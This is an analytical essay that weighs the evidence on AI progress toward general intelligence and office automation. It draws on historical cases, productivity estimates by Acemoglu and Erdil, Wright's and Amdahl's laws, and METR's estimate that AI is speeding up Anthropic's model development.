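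They also argued that AI would keep struggling with rare situations, and quoted the writer Ted Chiang's example of a self-driving car that crashes into an overturned lorry because its training data contained few overturned lorries. Progress in mathematics doesn't refute this argument. They were justified in saying that optimists had assumed too much, but this wasn't evidence of where LLMs would stop improving, and the limit they expected soonest did not appear.

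### Translation, expert systems and neural networks

Some early successes have led to the goal and others have not. On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed the press a computer translating Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the team had chosen the sentences to suit it. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machine translation might be a reality in important fields within three to five years.

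American government agencies funded a decade of machine translation research and then asked a committee, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess it. In 1966 ALPAC reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, with no immediate prospect of a useful system. The committee observed that the sentences from the 1954 demonstration read better than what newer systems produced from ordinary scientific text. The demonstration had been a poor sample of the task. Most of the American funding ended after the report.

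Bar-Hillel explained in 1960 that machine translation lacked knowledge of the world. His example was "The box was in the pen," in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A translation program would need a whole encyclopedia of such facts, and he thought it hopeless to try to supply one. He was right that translation requires this knowledge, but wrong that no machine could have enough of it. LLMs picked up enough from text to handle his sentence easily. Work on translation was also part of the path to LLMs. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, tested it mainly on translation. But good general translation came from a different method than the hand-written rules of 1954.

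XCON is the case that most closely resembles today's argument, because its success was commercial. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, which began using it in 1980 to check orders and work out which parts and cables each machine needed. By 1989 Digital's staff put the net return from XCON and its related systems at more than $40 million a year.

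Many companies then built their own expert systems. Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing Initiative aimed at much more general AI. By the late 1980s these hopes had collapsed. Mitchell explains that expert systems were brittle, meaning they often failed in new situations, because the experts had relied on common sense that was missing from the rules. XCON did not need common sense because Digital sold a limited catalogue of parts, and its engineers knew how they fitted together. Even so, the engineers had to keep rewriting the rules as the products changed. Digital would have saved the $40 million whether or not rules could capture medicine or law.

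Neural networks turned out differently. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple early network. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to grow into a machine that could walk, talk, see and write. In 1969 Papert and Marvin Minsky showed how little such networks could do. Three years later Dreyfus called the enthusiasm for them a perfect illustration of the first-step fallacy, though he conceded in a note that a complex enough network might learn.

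In the 1990s banks used LeCun's neural networks to read the amounts on cheques. This was valuable, but according to Mitchell the networks of that time didn't scale up to complex problems. Anyone who predicted from cheque reading that such networks would one day hold conversations would have seemed to commit the fallacy. Then, around 2010, larger datasets, faster parallel chips and better training methods removed the obstacle, which in Papert's terms had been partly cost and partly theory.

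| Early success | Hoped-for goal | Did the same method reach it? | Did another method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown translation, 1954 | Useful general translation | No | Yes, neural networks |
| Perceptron, 1958 | Machines that see, talk and write | Yes, if today's neural networks count as the same method | No |
| Chess programs, 1960s | World champion | Yes, in 1997 | Yes, neural networks, later |
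| XCON, 1980 | Expert systems throughout the professions | No | Partly, LLMs |

### Why these cases don't give a base rate

A base rate would be the share of promising early methods that went on to reach their goals. The table seems to show a rate of two in four, but even if the four cases were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The cases are famous stories, which people retell to make a point, so they aren't a random sample.

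Suppose that half of all promising methods succeed, and that writers retell 30% of the failures but only 10% of the successes. Readers would hear about three failures for every success and conclude that the success rate was 25%. Selective retelling could just as easily make the success rate look too high. Technology companies like to recall the sceptics who dismissed aeroplanes and telephones, and few people remember the devices that sceptics rightly dismissed.

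The count also depends on when it is made and how broadly one defines a method. Neural networks looked like a failure in 1990 and are a success today, provided a perceptron and a transformer count as the same method. If they don't, the table would have one success instead of two.

The record of earlier methods is even less informative when the goal is AGI, because if any of them had reached it, AGI would already exist. We would therefore see a long run of failures whether AGI was impossible or only a year away. For example, every attempt at sustained, controlled flight in a powered aeroplane failed until one succeeded in 1903.

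To get a real base rate, a researcher would have to choose cases by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as including every system that a leading AI journal called a breakthrough in a given year. They would also have to fix the goal and the deadline before counting. Tallying old forecasts wouldn't measure the same thing, because a forecaster can be right about the method and wrong about the date, as Simon was about chess.

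### How long a new paradigm would take

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that AGI must be far away if LLMs are a dead end. He describes AI methods as a family tree in which the transformer is a recent branch of deep learning, which is itself a branch of neural networks. He thinks AGI will probably descend at least from deep learning. LeCun would probably agree, and Alexander reads Gary Marcus as expecting deep learning to be combined with something else. So even if LLMs are the wrong branch, much of the work that led to them may also lead to AGI.

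To estimate the delay, Alexander again uses Lindy's law as a default. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the median wait for an equally important advance is another nine years. The law also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be at most a third of the time already passed, which is three years for an advance as big as the transformer and about five for one as big as deep learning (which he dates to 2010). He observes that believers in LLMs expect AGI to take roughly three to five years anyway.

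He also expects a new method to spread quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building up the computing power they now have. If LLMs stop improving, he predicts a few months of confusion while the companies try existing ideas, and then renewed progress.

Alexander is right that needing a new idea doesn't by itself imply a long wait. His figures are less convincing, because they give the chance of any advance as important as the transformer, and AGI would need one that supplies whatever is missing. If only half of such advances would do that, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 12%. If AGI needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a 25% chance, the chance of getting both in three years is about 6%. His list of landmarks also includes a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in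 2010. Another gap that long is less likely now that far more people work on AI, but it is still possible.

Existing computing power would help a new method that runs well on the same chips, but it would help less if the bottleneck were data. LeCun wants to train world models on video and other sensor readings, and a robot can't collect experience as fast as a company can download text. Alexander also says that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving, which would delay the search for a replacement. His one precedent for a quick recovery is the first reasoning model, which came out in September 2024, about when many people were beginning to doubt that simply making models larger would be enough.

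LeCun's timetable is slower than Alexander's, but not enormously. At Brown he said that within five years we might, at the very best, be convinced we are on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. Someone could accept everything LeCun says about LLMs and still consider AGI in the 2030s a serious possibility.

The charge of fallacy is therefore a good reply to someone who offers a useful LLM as proof that AGI is coming, because it shows that the inference is incomplete. Showing that the forecast is false would take a separate argument that LLMs lack something essential and can't acquire it. Bar-Hillel made such an argument about translation, but only half of it was right. The optimists of 1958 had no good reason to infer from a perceptron that machines would talk and write, but neural networks now do both.

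## From the tasks AI does now to tasks it cannot yet do

A forecast about office work requires only the assumption that AI will soon do other jobs as well as it now does some, not that it will reach AGI. Matt Shumer, whose company sells AI writing tools, made that argument in *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). His essay drew more than 55 million views on X in about a day, according to *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026).

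Shumer wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find the app finished. By then the AI had written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it and corrected the faults. He expected lawyers, accountants, doctors and consultants to have the same experience soon, and reported that people building these systems expected it in one to five years.

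In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. The same model writes programs, drafts contracts and analyses accounts, so a better model is usually better at all of them.
2. Programming came first because AI companies worked hardest on it, since it helps them build the next model.
3. The companies can now put the same effort into other work.
4. So other office work will follow, perhaps with a delay of about a year.

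Shumer called AI a "general substitute for cognitive work" that improves at everything at once. Ho and colleagues' combined scale gives him some support, because a single capability number predicts a model's scores on many different benchmarks fairly well. Shumer also cited the managing partner of a large law firm, who told him that AI became significantly more capable at legal work every couple of months. That is one lawyer's impression, and METR's trial of developers showed that such impressions can be unreliable.

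Other programmers confirmed much of what Shumer said about his own job. Fortune (2026) reported that many engineers had stopped writing code and now directed AI systems that wrote it. Sean Welsh, a technology consultant, agreed in Quillette's *Keep Calm and Adapt* that the new tools were great, but they still made mistakes when he used them, and he had not managed to walk away and return to a perfect application.

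Shumer went too far in claiming that if AI can do a task even passably today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks, but they still failed or needed help more than half the time, and much of this work was programming.

### Why programming may be a special case

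Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, who expects AI to transform office work by 2029, thinks Shumer overlooked a better explanation for why programming came first. A badly wrong program won't run, and automated tests catch many smaller faults. A company can therefore let a model attempt millions of programming problems and reward the successes without paying anyone to read the results. Kahn writes that there are "no compilers for law", so AI companies pay firms such as Mercor to recruit lawyers, doctors and accountants who can judge a model's work.

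Programming is also unusually rich in training data. Programmers have put vast amounts of working code online, often with records of bugs and their fixes. Law firms and hospitals keep most of their comparable records confidential.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If programming came first because companies gave it more attention, other work could catch up as soon as they turn to it. If it came first because computers can check it, the delay will last until someone finds a good way to grade the other work, and nobody knows how long that will take.

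Welsh adds that writing code is only part of making software. In 2010 the health service in Queensland, Australia, introduced a new payroll system for about 80,000 hospital workers. It had budgeted A$6 million but spent more than A$1.2 billion, and thousands of staff got the wrong pay or none. The system failed because the people who commissioned and built it had not properly understood the rules on shifts and overtime, and they launched it without enough testing. An AI working from the same mistaken description could write flawless code faster, but the system would still pay staff incorrectly.

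### How far the gains have spread

The best evidence for Shumer's essay when he wrote it was OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, in which professionals compare a model's work with an expert's. Kahn reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 matched experts across a wide range of tasks and beat them in many fields. But he doubts the scores, because human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them only 66%. He concludes that an automatic check on professional work might be wrong a third of the time.

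That probably overstates the error, since the human in each disagreement may be the one who is wrong. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, and graders make independent mistakes. If a human is right with probability q, two humans agree with this probability:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, so q ≈ 0.82

The automated grader, right with probability a, then agrees with a human this often:

0.82a + 0.18(1 − a) = 0.66, so a ≈ 0.75

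On these assumptions, the automated grader is wrong about a quarter of the time and a human expert about 18% of the time. Most companies couldn't accept the automated grader's error rate in unsupervised work, but many already accept something like the human one. Random errors also pull scores towards 50%. A model whose work was better than the expert's in 30% of cases would score 37%, so GDPval understates how far a weaker model is behind the experts and how far a stronger one is ahead.

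A model can be useful well before it can work alone. In *Real AI Agents and Real Work* (One Useful Thing), Ethan Mollick describes a routine from OpenAI's paper. An expert lets the AI try a task first, reviews the result, asks for corrections once or twice, and does the job themselves if that fails. The paper estimated that experts working this way would finish 40% faster and at 60% lower cost. Savings like these would make AI valuable in many professions without showing that it could replace anyone in them.

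Later evidence suggests that the gains have spread widely but not very deeply. *Most of the time AI is still just 'minimally sufficient'* (Bove, 2026) reports that when MIT researchers studied thousands of workplace tasks, in results published in April 2026, AI could meet only low standards and might still make serious mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes earlier experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in the leading models cut the time people needed by 8%. METR's time horizons were more than tripling every year even at their slower, original rate, though the two figures measure different things. People who work with AI still have to read its output, check it and decide what to do, so a large gain in what a model can do alone may save them only a little time.

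METR's tests of work that requires judgment help distinguish between the two explanations for why AI is further ahead in programming than in other work. AI companies want models that can do AI research at least as much as they want models that can write code, so they have not neglected research. Yet the models' designs for AI evaluations are still unusable despite some improvement, while their mathematics, which a computer can often check, has improved enormously. This fits Kahn's explanation better than Shumer's.

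The wider economy has changed less than either kind of test might suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity still appeared small. This is weak evidence about capability, because adoption takes time. Ten months after Shumer's essay, it is too early to reject a forecast of up to five years, but most office workers have not had the experience he described.

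### Brooks on performance and competence

Shumer's argument is persuasive partly because it would be a good argument about a person. Someone who could design, write and test a large program in an afternoon could probably learn to review contracts. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, warned against reasoning about machines this way in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we assume she can also tell us how to pay on the bus. We infer general competence from one performance, and with people we are usually right.

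Brooks's example was a computer that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who wrote that label would also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether it is edible. The computer could only label more pictures. Brooks saw no conflict between the narrowness of such systems and their usefulness, and added that they were still of great value to search engines.

Today's models easily answer all of Brooks's Frisbee questions. Someone who predicted this from the photo labeller in 2017 would have been right, but the labeller was poor evidence, because the later ability came mostly from training on text. Brooks warned against inferring one ability from another, and that warning still holds. We know from long experience which abilities go together in people, but for AI models we have to measure this, and the answer can change when companies change their training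 methods.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. An adult who couldn't count the letters in a short word could not prove a theorem, but language models that miscounted letters went on to do advanced mathematics. An error on an easy task is much weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than about a person's.

Brooks also called "learning" a "suitcase word", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word that carries many meanings. The term also fits "legal work", which covers summarising a contract, negotiating one and taking responsibility for it in court. An AI model's success at summarising contracts is little evidence about how well it would do the other two.

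### Erdil's case for expecting more

Present abilities can also lead people to expect too little, as Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He thinks most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks it can't do yet. Forecasters who start from what it does now tend to leave those tasks out and imagine only cheaper and better versions of the same tools. Like sceptics, Erdil firmly separates the value of today's tools from the future of AI, but his forecast is more optimistic than those of most people who rely on current trends.

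His main example is a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne on which jobs computers might take over. They assumed that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every situation. Computers would therefore do best where people could state the problem precisely and measure success. Frey and Osborne concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. Welsh notes that a 2016 OECD paper put the figure at 9% by looking at the separate tasks within each job. The assumption about rules attracted less attention than the dispute over those percentages, but it turned out to be wrong, since LLMs now do many things that nobody knows how to write rules for.

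Erdil gives another example from 2016, when the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table did not include answering questions, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities people cared about most by 2025.

Frey and Osborne's emphasis on measurable success resembles Kahn's point about automated tests. Erdil accepts that clear criteria still matter, but now because they make it easier to train models by rewarding success. Such criteria have not always been necessary, since LLMs learned to write fluent prose by predicting text, without anyone defining good prose. Kahn has identified a real obstacle for present training methods, but another method might avoid it.

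These examples show that lists of current abilities leave out important future ones, but not which abilities will come next or when. Someone in 2016 who expected AI to do things missing from Ng's table might have predicted household robots, and that prediction would not yet have come true.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Erdil was mainly criticizing an estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the economy's overall productivity gain is roughly the share of activity that becomes cheaper multiplied by how much cheaper it becomes. If tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.5%.

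Erdil reconstructs the estimate as follows:

1. LLMs could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages.
2. About 23% of those would be worth automating, so the share that becomes cheaper is 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%.
3. AI saves about 30% of the labour cost on these tasks. Labour is about half of their total cost, so the total cost falls by 15%.
4. Producing the same output for 85% of the cost is a productivity gain of 1 ÷ 0.85 − 1 = 17.6%.
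5. The gain to the economy is 4.6% × 17.6%, or about 0.8% over ten years.

Acemoglu's own result was slightly lower. He found that total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it, would rise by at most 0.66% in ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his exact inputs beside those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula:

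| | Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Labour cost saved | Labour share | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| Erdil's version of Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 30% | 50% | 0.8% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |

Erdil's rounding raises the result only to 0.69%. The rest of the difference comes from his fourth step, which Acemoglu's formula doesn't include. Neither affects his criticism that the 20% measures what LLMs might do and leaves out whatever AI learns to do later. He considers the estimate reasonable for "LLMs, but better". The 23% is also a doubtful input, because it comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology with different costs.

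Acemoglu's figure may be too low even if AI never learns a new kind of task. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* put its 8% yearly time saving into a formula similar to his. Extending the trend over ten years gave a 175% productivity gain on the affected tasks. Multiplying that by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57% gives about 20% for the whole economy. Unlike Acemoglu's calculation, this one includes tasks not worth automating. Counting only the 23% of affected tasks that he treated as worth automating would reduce the result to about 4.6%. That is still seven times his estimate, though it depends on the trend lasting for a decade.

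Users of the formula have to supply their own estimate of how capable AI will become, so the formula can't predict it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, considers several scenarios for 2030. According to the MIT Stone Center, productivity gains over six years range from 0.7% in the modest scenario to 13.4% in the extreme one, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

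Acemoglu defended his view in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, and put the ten-year gain at about 0.55%. He said that most studies of AI and productivity look at easy, well-defined tasks, and that these are not typical of the economy. He had made the same point in his paper about work that depends heavily on context and has no objective measure of success. If he is right, the savings found in those studies will shrink as companies try AI on harder work. He also said that very large gains from automation would require something close to AGI, which he doubts is near.

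By his own formula, if AI could profitably help with every task in the economy but still saved only 27% of the labour cost, the total gain would be 0.27 × 0.535, or about 14%. Larger gains would need much larger savings, which means AI that does most of the work itself.

Despite their different estimates, Acemoglu and Erdil therefore both think that better versions of today's tools would have modest effects and that human-level AI would have enormous ones. They disagree about how likely human-level AI is, and even a small chance of it can greatly raise the average gain. Suppose there is a 90% chance of Acemoglu's 0.66% gain and a 10% chance that human-level AI doubles output. The most likely gain is still 0.66%, but the average is almost 11%.

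Acemoglu's doubts about AGI rest largely on what models do badly now, such as judging the mood of a room or connecting ideas from distant fields. Current weaknesses are poor evidence for a ten-year forecast, and the recent proofs in mathematics have made his point about connecting ideas harder to defend. By October 2026 he was emphasising a different weakness. In Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he grants that the models are impressively capable but suspects companies are building "distorted intelligence", which becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more from it. The economist Joshua Gans replied that an AI could be both superintelligent and distorted.

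Slow economic growth would not prove Erdil wrong about capability either. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. But they think growth of 4% to 5% a year is a much more reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years than growth above 10%, because the economy responds with long delays. Growth of 4% to 5% would still be far more than Acemoglu expects.

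### Forecasting from the brain

Erdil accepts that trends are often the best guide for tasks AI already does with some competence. They are little help with tasks where every model scores close to zero, because there is no slope to extend. For those he starts from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do the work, and asks what resources it needs. He measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and lists four requirements:

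- **Running:** about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate for the brain.
- **Training:** about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10¹⁵ per second for the roughly one billion seconds before a person turns 30.
- **Data:** as much as a person takes in while growing up.
- **A learning algorithm:** one that takes up far less than 100 megabytes, since the genome has to contain it, and that evolution found using far less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

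Erdil thinks AI companies can already meet the first three requirements for most tasks, so the algorithm is what they lack. He doesn't know how much computation it will take to find one. He therefore spreads the probability evenly over every factor of ten between the amount people have used so far, which he puts at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP, and evolution's upper limit of 10⁴⁵. He expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three factors of ten:

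P(human-level AI by 2030) = 3 ÷ (45 − 30) = 20%

Starting from 10²⁶ instead would give 3 ÷ 19, or 16%. Erdil then halves the 20% to 10% to allow for mistakes in the model. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because companies could make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation to train and run it.

The even spread is the weakest part of this calculation. Erdil calls it conservative, but there is no evidence that the right algorithm is as likely to turn up at 10³¹ FLOP as at 10⁴⁴. The upper limit comes from physics, not from an estimate of how much searching researchers will need. Unlike evolution, they know something about what they are looking for, so they might need far less. If the limit were 10³⁶, the same formula would give 50%. If the search needed at least 10³⁴, the chance by 2030 would be zero. The resulting 10% to 20% is a reasonable way to express ignorance,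 but it deserves less weight than a forecast based on measurements.

The data requirement is also doubtful for physical skills, because robots lack the experience of the world that Yann LeCun thinks LLMs are missing.

Erdil's approach also predicts the order in which abilities will arrive, which is easier to test. It builds on Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than many things people find difficult, such as chess. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine the algorithms for seeing and moving, but very little time to refine those for science. Erdil therefore expected scientific reasoning to be relatively easy to automate, although the study behind Acemoglu's 20% had treated scientific skill as a sign that a job would resist LLMs. The mathematical results of 2026 and the continuing lack of household robots both fit his prediction.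 They also fit Kahn's explanation, since computers can check proofs. The two accounts differ on scientific work that no computer can grade, such as choosing which experiment to run. If models master that work soon, it will support Erdil's account. For now, the poor evaluation designs in METR's tests favour Kahn's.

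## How usefulness can cause further improvement

An AI model's usefulness may be both a sign of future progress and one of its causes. Useful products bring in money that pays for computing power and researchers, and useful models do some of the research on their successors.

In the worked example, a tool's usefulness left the odds between steady progress and a plateau at 1 to 1. If the tool's success pays for research that would not otherwise happen, steady progress becomes more likely, at least for anyone who had not already allowed for this effect.

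### From sales to better models

The commercial loop has four steps:

1. People pay for a useful product.
2. The revenue, and investors' hopes of more, pay for computing power and researchers.
3. These produce a better model.
4. The better model attracts more customers or does work they will pay more for.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published figures in January 2026 that fit this account:

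| OpenAI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion |
| Computing power | 0.2 gigawatts | 0.6 gigawatts | about 1.9 gigawatts |

Revenue and computing power both roughly tripled each year. That doesn't show which caused which, since a company needs more computing power to serve more customers even if it never trains another model. Revenue growth across the leading companies then sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts it at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. He attributes the acceleration to Anthropic, and warns that its growth may slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

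At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital investment for the year, most of it for AI. Revenue from AI was far too small to cover that, so this investment depends mainly on what investors expect customers to pay later. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts are therefore partly self-fulfilling, because investors provide more money to improve AI when they expect it to improve.

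### Wright's law

Selling more of a product can also make it cheaper to produce. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law generalises this:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

Each doubling of n, the total ever produced, cuts the cost by the same share, 1 − 2^(−b). If b is about 0.32, that share is 20%, and ten doublings bring the cost down to about 11% of where it began. A factory with constant output doubles its total by the end of the second year, then the fourth, the eighth and the sixteenth. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so costs keep falling at a steady rate only if sales keep growing.

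Solar power grew through this loop, but a solar panel only has to produce the same electricity more cheaply. Wright's law describes how the cost of making roughly the same thing falls as more of it is made, so in AI it applies best to making chips and running existing models. A model that does last year's work at a tenth of the price is more useful without being more capable. Lower costs can still improve capability indirectly, because researchers can afford more experiments and models can run longer on each problem.

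Demand for chips can also grow faster than supply. Todd thinks the price of computing power may be rising, as it would if better algorithms were making chips more valuable faster than factories could produce them. That would be a sign of progress, but each dollar of revenue would buy less computing power.

### Where the commercial loop can break

Because spending is so far ahead of revenue, investors could break the loop by losing confidence while the tools were still improving. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites a Bank of America survey of fund managers from November 2026. The share who thought companies were overinvesting in AI exceeded the share who thought the opposite by a record 38 percentage points. Just over half expected at least one of the largest builders of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months. The survey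 shows that useful tools don't guarantee funding, although the cuts had not happened, and a company that cut its spending would still have the data centres it had already built.

The loop can also fail if each improvement costs more than the last. Suppose each new generation of models costs three times as much to develop as the one before and brings in twice the revenue. If development takes half of revenue now, it will take 75% after one generation and 112.5% after two. The company could then no longer fund development from sales, even though its tools had become more useful each time. The loop continues only if revenue grows at least as fast as the cost of the next improvement, so revenue from a tool whose value holds steady can fund only a constant amount of research.

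Progress might not need ever larger training runs, though. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in capability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of its training computation have typically been too high.

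Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so a large part of what revenue buys is experiments. A funding cut would therefore slow the search for better algorithms, even if companies could still afford to train a model of the usual size. Kaplan's account also makes the second loop more important, because AI may be able to help find those algorithms.

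### Amdahl's law

When AI speeds up only part of a research project, the rest of the work limits the gain. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same point in 1967 about programs that ran partly on parallel processors. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast, the whole speeds up by:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI makes half the work on a project go ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05)). Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast.

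| Share of the work sped up | Overall gain if that share goes 10 times as fast | Overall gain if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Large gains come only when AI can do nearly every part of research. A model that writes code very well but can't choose an experiment might speed up research only modestly. If a later model could also choose experiments, research might speed up suddenly.

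Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but people do more of a task when it takes less time. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half of researchers' time, even instant coding could only have doubled their output of code, because the other work would still take time. An eightfold rise means that either the mix changed or much of the extra code is of little value.

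Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion with which some colleagues disagree, tried to work out how much more research this code represents. His simplest model is:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

With eight times the code and no change in other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa then varied how easily code can substitute for other work, and the estimate stayed between about 2.75 and 3.1. If code substitutes poorly, coding must have become more than 20 times faster per hour, and researchers have moved most of their time to other work. If it substitutes very well, coding is only about four times faster, and they now spend nearly all their time coding.

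The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa's rough central estimate from METR's 2025 trial is that developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4. After also allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, he estimates that researchers' output rose by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and Kwa's final estimate is a factor of about 2.5.

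More productive researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Kwa borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take about a 3.5-fold gain. These figures depend on estimated exponents, but they show how Anthropic's staff could accurately report huge gains in coding while progress on the company's models sped up much less.

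Staff surveys don't establish how much faster research is going. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median answer was that AI had raised people's output fourfold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the survey evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged it weak because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

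METR therefore looked at how fast the models were improving. Anthropic invited METR's staff, who spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data on performance, computing power and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

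According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

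When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. It's also possible that Anthropic sped up more than the rest of the industry.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that share means AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's simplest calculation gave almost the same number, but the agreement is weak evidence for it because both results depend on guesses.

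Several other causes could have produced the acceleration:

- **Larger training runs.** METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.
- **Reasoning models.** Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seemed to coincide with their arrival in 2024. Most of METR's baseline period came after that, so the same change can't easily explain a further doubling.
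- **Human discoveries.** Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances in Claude Mythos Preview, its leading model of April 2026, and concluded that they had made them without significant help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the statement. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% refers to the later period.
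- **More experiments.** Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power.

Tadepalli's objection is the most serious, because the computing power researchers use for experiments is separate from what is used to train the final model. Suppose AI doubled researchers' output and Anthropic doubled the computing power for their experiments to match. By Greenblatt's formula, progress would be twice as fast, but AI alone would have made it only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. AI would then account for 46% of the increase, and Tadepalli also puts its share at under half.

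He infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives. Figures on how the company divides its computing power would test that inference, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish them. How much of the acceleration came from the extra computing power matters less for the argument from usefulness. If Anthropic bought that computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, and paid for it by selling Claude, then usefulness caused that part of the acceleration too.

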